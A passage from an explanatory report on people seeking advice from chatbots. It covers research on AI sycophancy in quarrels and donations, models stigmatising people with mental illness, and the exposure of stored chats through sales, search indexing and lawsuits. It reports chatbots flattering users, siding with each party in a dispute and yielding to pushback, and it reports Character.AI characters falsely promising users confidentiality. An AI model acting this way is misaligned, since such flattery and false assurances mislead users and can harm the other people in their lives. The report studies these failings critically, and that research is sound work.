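The researchers also took 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers decide who was at fault. They chose only posts where readers had blamed the poster, and the models took the poster's side in 51% of them. That choice made the human rate zero, so the comparison doesn't show how often an ordinary friend would have sided with the poster. Maier and colleagues also object that most of the human replies in the research came from Reddit, where people like to argue. Cheng and colleagues checked their results on the quarrels against judgments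 from paid online workers and reached the same conclusion.

The researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out how flattery affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either defended or blamed them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had told it to treat the person's behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings on seven-point scales were with the flattering reply.

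| Rating | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In real quarrels, participants who read a flattering reply were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship than the others. This measure combined willingness to apologise, to do something to improve the situation and to change one's own behaviour. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 50% of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

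However, participants got only the equivalent of the first two replies to the woman with the pregnant sister, never the third. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from condemnation making them sorry. The researchers also didn't know who had been at fault in the real quarrels, and the disapproving chatbot may have persuaded some people to apologise when they had done nothing wrong.

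*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer comparison, a neutral AI that set out several points of view without agreeing or disagreeing. In a test with 1,099 people, those who talked once to a flattering AI about a conflict blamed the other person no more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. This suggests that condemnation may explain much of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found, although blaming someone is not the same as refusing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as agreement. If they are right, a chatbot that only lists both sides may also fail to correct people.

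In the first experiment, some replies had the warm tone of a close friend and others sounded like a machine, but tone had no detectable effect on whether people thought they were right or wanted to make amends. In the second, the researchers told half the participants that a person had written the reply. Those participants trusted it more, but flattery affected both groups' judgment about equally. People's judgment depended on whether the reply endorsed the action, so developers could presumably make a chatbot less flattering without making it cold.

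### Three weeks of being understood

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most discussed personal matters with an AI every other day, and the rest had no AI. By the end, those with the flattering AI felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 for the neutral AI. The flattered group was also slightly less satisfied with its real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), but spent no less time with other people. These differences are small, and three weeks is too short to show whether they would grow or fade.

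In a separate study, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose the flattering one as the AI they most wanted to continue with. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. If users in the British poll felt the same way, many may have called AI more helpful than their friends because it seemed to understand them, and not because its advice was better.

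### Do newer models still flatter?

Cheng and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave similar Reddit quarrels to four newer ones: ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They reached the models through both the public websites and the APIs, the direct connections that developers and most researchers use.

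On average across four measures, between 57.4% (Gemini) and 81.6% (ChatGPT) of the websites' replies counted as sycophantic. For every company except DeepSeek, the website's replies were more sycophantic than the API's, so studies that use only APIs may underestimate how much sycophancy ordinary users encounter. This may be because companies give their consumer chatbots extra instructions to be warm and supportive, but Klem and Peters could not test this.

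Three of the four measures count behaviour that can be simple good manners, such as softening criticism or accepting someone's feelings. The third reply to the woman with the pregnant sister would probably count as sycophantic on at least one of them, because it opens by telling her that her motive makes sense. The fourth measure is better. Klem and Peters described 1,000 quarrels from each side in separate chats and counted how often the model cleared both people. DeepSeek did so in 43% of quarrels on its website and 82.3% through its API, while ChatGPT did so 24.2 percentage points more often on its website than through its API. A model that clears both people may be telling each of them what they want to hear, but two friends who each heard one side might also reach opposite verdicts, and the study has no human comparison.

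Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports a lower figure from real conversations. It analysed about 38,000 in which people asked the company's own model, Claude, what to do in their lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them and in 25% of those about relationships, where it sometimes agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude and 9% when they did not, so users who argue may be more likely to get the answer they wanted.

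Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship problems in which users push back in these ways. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in relationship advice about half as often as Opus 4.6. The test was hard because each model had to continue real conversations in which an earlier Claude had already given in. But Anthropic graded its own product with another of its own models, and it notes that other changes between the two versions may have helped.

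Developers can also go too far in reducing flattery. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), which describes a training method for doing so, warns that a model trained to push back may criticise users who did nothing wrong. That would be unfair, and it could drive away people who came to a chatbot because they dread criticism.

### Advice about real money

How much people lose by asking a chatbot depends on how honest a person would have been instead. Maier and colleagues' donation experiment had a better human comparison than Reddit because its human advisers chatted live and had much the same instructions as the AI. About a quarter of the 572 participants were advisers. The rest decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out the winner's decision.

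The AI adviser, ChatGPT-5.5, affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. But the humans challenged people in only 3% of conversations, and the AI never did. Strangers may flatter people less than a chatbot does but still be too polite or uninterested to correct them. The humans wrote an average of about 65 words per conversation, while the AI wrote 525.

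People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could easily be due to chance, but a modest effect is still possible. The results are compatible with the AI lowering the average by as much as about £10, or raising it by up to about £1, compared with no advice.

Donations may have been similar partly because the AI and human advisers recommended almost the same amount, £36.70 and £35.90 respectively, when they recommended one at all. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly how it would split the money, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. Maier and colleagues conclude that it adapted to whoever it was advising. Such an adviser will seldom change a decision, good or bad. The experiment also had no correct answer for the advisers to point out, unlike a quarrel in which someone owes an apology.

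### The people a chatbot does judge

Chatbots can judge too little, but they can also be harsh, especially towards people other than the user. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025) tested models with short descriptions of invented people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary troubles. The models answered standard questions from surveys of stigma among the American public. They expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions, and this included larger and newer models. In other tests they encouraged clients' delusions, probably out of sycophancy.

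*Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026) builds on this method by examining the models' reasoning as well as their final answers. It adds four conditions, including eating disorders and borderline personality disorder, which carries stigma even among clinicians. Like the earlier research, it found that the race and gender of the person described did not affect the results.

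These tests measure what a model says about a third person, and the model may be gentler with a user who has the same condition as that person. But people often ask for advice about someone else. A man could ask whether to trust the children with his brother, who has schizophrenia, and get a reply that is kind to him but unfair to his brother. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies about quarrels were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

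Chatbot replies can also stigmatise users. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, a review of research on drug and alcohol problems, describes a study in which models often used labels such as "addict" and "alcoholic", particularly when the user had used them first. Some people choose these words for themselves and find them useful. But when someone uses them out of shame, a chatbot that agrees by repeating them may deepen that person's self-stigma.

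## Who can see the question: stored chats, employers and classmates

People confide in a chatbot partly because they believe nobody is listening. Usually nobody is reading as they type, but the company that runs the chatbot generally keeps a copy of the conversation, and people nearby may notice that they are using a chatbot. A student who asks a chatbot at midnight why their code loops endlessly avoids the lecturer's reaction, but the question may stay on a server for a long time, and a flatmate may glance at the screen.

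A stored chat matters most when it reaches someone the user never had in mind. Since 2025, a bankruptcy, a confusing checkbox and several lawsuits have each exposed or risked exposing chats to such people.

### Character.AI's users and the sale of their chats

On Character.AI, people create characters and chat with them. The company behind the platform filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026 (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). It describes its product as entertainment, but some characters posed as therapists or physicians. Users' conversations covered self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026).

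Some of the characters told users that these conversations were private. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a "therapist" that two consumer groups had tested: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the US Trustee's office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, found similar replies, including one from a character that called itself "a safe, confidential space". Yet the privacy policy, which the company had updated on 1 July while already looking for a buyer, allowed it to transfer personal information if somebody bought the business. A language model can generate a promise of confidentiality, but it has no control over the company's database.

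On 16 November, a new company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition signed a contract to buy the Character.AI platform, including the chats, for $10 million, unless someone bid more at auction. Rijo (2026) describes the terms in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The sale depended on a court order that let the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI's promises in the contract about users' privacy would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after that.

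A week later, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale. It covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to people registered as minors. Character.AI has only about 12 million active users a month worldwide, so many of those accounts must be dormant or duplicates. Someone who confided in a "therapist" two years ago and then deleted the app might never hear that the chats were for sale.

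A nickname would not have protected users much. The Illinois Attorney General notes that each chat was linked to the user's profile and IP address (a number that identifies an internet connection), and that the data included risk scores for users the company had flagged. Under the proposed terms, the buyer could ignore requests to delete data and pass the chats to another owner without telling users. The attorneys general asked the court to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Keeping Kids Safe* that the court had already ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman. The judge makes the decision after the ombudsman advises on what a sale would mean for users.

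Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denies selling user data to a data buyer. It says the chats are moving with the platform so that users can keep their accounts and histories, and that no accounts or data of under-18s will transfer. The sale still needs the court's approval, and the judge scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026.

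Leaving out minors' accounts meets one of the states' main demands. The exclusion may not cover everyone who wrote to the characters as a child, since some children give a false age and others have since turned 18. Adults' chats will go to the buyer unless the court decides otherwise. The company says the buyer is committed to its existing privacy standards, but the announcement includes no terms to enforce this.

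It is also unclear how far the old privacy policy would bind the buyer. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley in October that a buyer would have to follow the policy unless users agreed to a change. The attorneys general, who objected after the November contract appeared, concluded that the buyer would not have to follow it. The court's order should settle this, and users have had no direct say in it.

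If the sale goes through, the new owner's staff could in principle read the same chats the old owner's staff could. These people are strangers to most users, so they don't threaten a user's standing in the way the Adviser did in the Indian experiment, where villagers feared the opinion of someone they would meet again. The greater danger is that the chats are passed on to someone who knows the user or makes decisions about them, such as an insurer or an employer. The attorneys general object that nothing in the proposed deal would prevent that.

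### Chats that turned up in search results

In 2025, people who knew the user could find some ChatGPT conversations by searching the web. ChatGPT let users create a link to share a conversation. For a short time, the window that displayed the link also had an unticked box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with smaller text underneath about web searches. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had indexed over 4,500 shared conversations, some of them highly personal. OpenAI then removed the option, and its head of security said it had made accidental sharing too easy.

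*The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences* (Willison, 2025) explains why people might have ticked the box that let search engines list a shared chat without meaning to publish anything. To understand the option, they had to know that a link can be public yet hard to guess, that search engines keep an index, and that ChatGPT could choose what went into it. Many people also click through any dialog that stands between them and what they want. Willison adds that hardly anyone would want a private chat to appear on Google, so a user could reasonably assume that the option meant something else.

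Clearer wording may not be enough to stop people from sharing chats by accident. Futurism reported in June 2025 that people were unknowingly publishing humiliating secrets through Meta's AI app. Willison's screenshot from August shows a button marked "Post to feed" and an explanation that anyone could see the result, though he points out that Meta might have improved the wording since June. Fortune also found conversations with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in Google's results.

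This kind of exposure is especially bad for somebody who fears judgment, because a classmate, a boss or a former partner could read the chat. But it affected very few of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, because only those who created a link were at risk. They could include someone who only wanted to show one friend a conversation about a break-up.

### Chats as evidence

Lawsuits can expose chats that users never shared. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The general duty to keep new chats ended that September, and OpenAI said it had gone back to removing deleted chats within 30 days.

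In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed. OpenAI (2025) formally objected. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, the company had offered to search for conversations that involved the news organisations and produce only those, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it had a filter against reproducing copyrighted text.

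Judge Wang considered users' privacy and thought three safeguards were enough, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026): the 20 million logs were a small part of the tens of billions OpenAI held, the company would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited how the other side could use the logs. In a case like this, the people who read the logs are normally the other side's lawyers and experts. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Judge Wang had earlier found that OpenAI failed to show how its users' privacy was at risk under these conditions.

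Removing names protects people less than it seems to, because their questions can still identify them. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), researchers used a language model to search users' ChatGPT histories for personal information and found it in 34.5% of messages. Users rarely stated their age (1.5%) or gender (0.3%) outright. They mostly revealed themselves through context, such as details of their studies, money, health or relationships. For example, if a teacher mentioned a rare illness, a small town and the town's only school, people who live there could identify the teacher without a name.

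Health information is particularly common. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that 21.3% of about 180,000 ChatGPT conversations contained explicit personal health information. In 3.6%, the researchers rated the risk as high because users had revealed details such as a stigmatised condition or the hospital that treated them. At the same rate, 20 million conversations would include more than 4 million with personal health information, though this is a rough guide because the people in the study may not be typical. The protective order therefore matters more than the missing names. A lawyer looking for copied newspaper articles has no reason to find out who the teacher is, and would break the order by using the log for anything else.

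Sometimes, though, a court wants the chats of one identified person. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that a US federal judge ordered the release, with most redactions removed, of ChatGPT conversations related to the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had tried to keep them confidential. Few people's chats will matter this much to a court, but people also go to court over divorces, dismissals and debts, which they may have discussed with a chatbot.

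Legal privilege lets people keep certain confidential conversations out of court, such as those in which a client seeks a lawyer's advice. American federal courts also recognise a privilege for psychotherapy. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) warns that people who use a chatbot for legal worries or emotional support do not get the same protection. An employee who is too ashamed to tell a lawyer about falsified expenses, and asks a chatbot first, may therefore create evidence that a talk with the lawyer would not have created. A talk with a friend is not privileged either, but the friend may forget it and is unlikely to have a transcript.

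Users also can't rely on a company's normal deletion period if a court intervenes. A company in a lawsuit can get into trouble for deleting chats, even if its users want them deleted. In July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting ChatGPT logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

Other people may read chats as a routine part of business. In a proposed class action in September 2026, two ChatGPT users alleged that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The court has yet to rule on the claim. In a separate privacy case, OpenAI argued that the user had agreed to terms that let it disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy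 Suit* (2026). AI browser extensions have also shared users' prompts and identifiers with third-party trackers, according to earlier research by Vekaria and colleagues described in *Tracking Conversations* (2026).

### Do privacy worries keep anxious people away?

Cases like these could drive away the people who most want private help if those people also worry most about privacy. The best evidence on this point is Moore and colleagues' survey about library chat, although librarians, not AI, answered that chat. Anxiety drew students to the chat but also made them worry about privacy, which held them back.

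Statisticians call this a suppression effect. In the survey, anxiety draws people to chatbots, but privacy concerns put the same people off. Simply comparing chatbot use among more and less anxious people therefore underestimates the effect of anxiety. Its full size appears only when comparing people with the same level of privacy concern.

That is why, once the researchers allowed for privacy concern, each extra point of anxiety raised the odds of a stronger intention to use the chat by 51% instead of 32%. Each extra point of privacy concern lowered those odds by 29%. Suppose half of a group of students say they are likely to use the chat (an invented figure). The odds would then change as follows.

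| Change from the original group | Share likely to use the chat |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One point more anxious | 57% |
| One point more anxious, same privacy concern | 60% |
| One point more concerned about privacy, same anxiety | 42% |

On these figures, privacy concern weakened the chat's appeal to anxious students but did not cancel it. A student who was one point more anxious would also have to be about 1.2 points more concerned about privacy for the two effects to cancel out. Moore and colleagues warn that a badly designed service could cancel the appeal.

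Reassuring anxious students may be difficult, because they were more concerned about privacy than other students who saw the same risk in the chat. Students who thought the privacy policy was effective were no less concerned than others once the researchers accounted for perceived risk. A good policy might still help by making the chat seem less risky, but the survey can't show whether it does, because students answered it only once. Moore and colleagues also note that people often say they care about privacy and then act as if they don't.

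We don't know how these figures would change with a chatbot. Anxious students should find a chatbot more attractive because there is no librarian to feel foolish in front of, but they may trust a technology company with their questions less than they trust their own university.

Other surveys suggest that privacy concerns deter few people. Hardly any of the Australian students who didn't use AI feedback mentioned privacy, and people choosing a listener for emotional support cared more about whether they would be judged than about confidentiality. The sealed-envelope surveys also suggest that people are less inhibited by someone who will read their answers later than by someone who is listening as they answer.

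That makes the record easy to ignore, which helps people who would otherwise ask nobody. It also means that people may type things they would have left out if they had thought about who might read them. The teenagers who hid self-injury from their therapists, for fear that their parents would find out, have much more to lose from a chat history on a shared family computer than a student asking about loops does.

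### Being seen to use AI

People can also lose standing when others know they asked AI, even if nobody reads what they asked. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) tested whether worry about this affects people at work. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote jobs, to sort images into categories. Each worker gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change the answer to match it. The job paid $10. A human resources specialist would rate the workers, and the top 30% would get an offer to do the job again for double the pay.

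Almog randomly varied what that specialist could see, and told the workers what that was. In the private group, the specialist saw only how many of a worker's final answers were correct. In the public group, the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. The third group was like the public one, but workers also learned that the specialist had heard about their good record on Upwork. Everyone had the same AI, so its speed, cost and quality cannot explain any difference between the groups.

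| Outcome | AI use hidden | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers relied on the AI about 14% less when the evaluator could see how much they relied on it, switching to its answer about four fewer times per hundred images. Their accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points. Both differences are statistically significant at the 1% level. Workers spent two seconds longer on their first answers, but these were no more accurate, and they did not become better at telling when the AI was right.

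The workers did this even though they knew the specialist had been told to judge them only on how accurate they would be in the same task with the same AI. Following the AI more often would have improved that accuracy. Telling workers that the specialist knew about their good record did not help either.

To find out what the workers were afraid of, Almog also asked them after the task to choose whether the public feedback on their Upwork profile should emphasise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgment. Workers who learned that the feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more or less than average were more than twice as likely as the others to choose confidence in their judgment. So they seem to have worried less about looking lazy than about looking unable to make up their own minds.

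Unlike the people who overestimated how harshly a stranger would judge them, the freelancers expected a penalty for using AI that their peers did impose. In a second job, Almog had returning workers rate one another. Their pay depended on how accurate their eventual partner would be, but they still marked people down for using AI. Three extra switches to the AI's answer lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

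Workers in Almog's experiment saw a recommendation for every image without asking for one, so the experiment measures reluctance to follow advice rather than to seek it. People who must open a chatbot and type a question can also decide not to ask, or wait until nobody is looking. Using a chatbot that writes whole paragraphs may also look lazier than using a label on an image.

Other research finds that people think less of AI users. Almog cites experiments by Reif, Larrick and Soll, published in PNAS in 2025, in which people who used AI at work expected others to doubt their competence and motivation, and others did. Almog also cites a study by Haiyang Yang and colleagues, in which physicians who read about a colleague relying on generative AI thought the colleague had weaker clinical skills. Ling, Kale and Imas found that people under-reported their use of AI even in a university survey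 with little at stake. If students do the same elsewhere, many surveys of chatbot use give figures that are too low.

Almog points out that digital advice leaves a trace that an employer can check, whereas it is hard to say after a meeting who had which idea. A junior analyst who asks a colleague how to build a spreadsheet reveals this gap in their knowledge to one person. If the analyst asks a chatbot on a company account, a manager with access to the logs could see every such question from the past year. The manager might never look, but the analyst knows that they could.

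In a classroom, other students can see who uses AI. One student described a seminar in which classmates avoided AI even though the rules allowed it. Permission removes the risk of punishment, but classmates may still think that someone who uses AI can't do the work. At home, the same students could ask a chatbot anything without anyone noticing. A university that requires students to declare their use of AI takes away some of that privacy. Such a rule may encourage honesty, but it could also deter students who turned to a chatbot because they were afraid of looking incapable.
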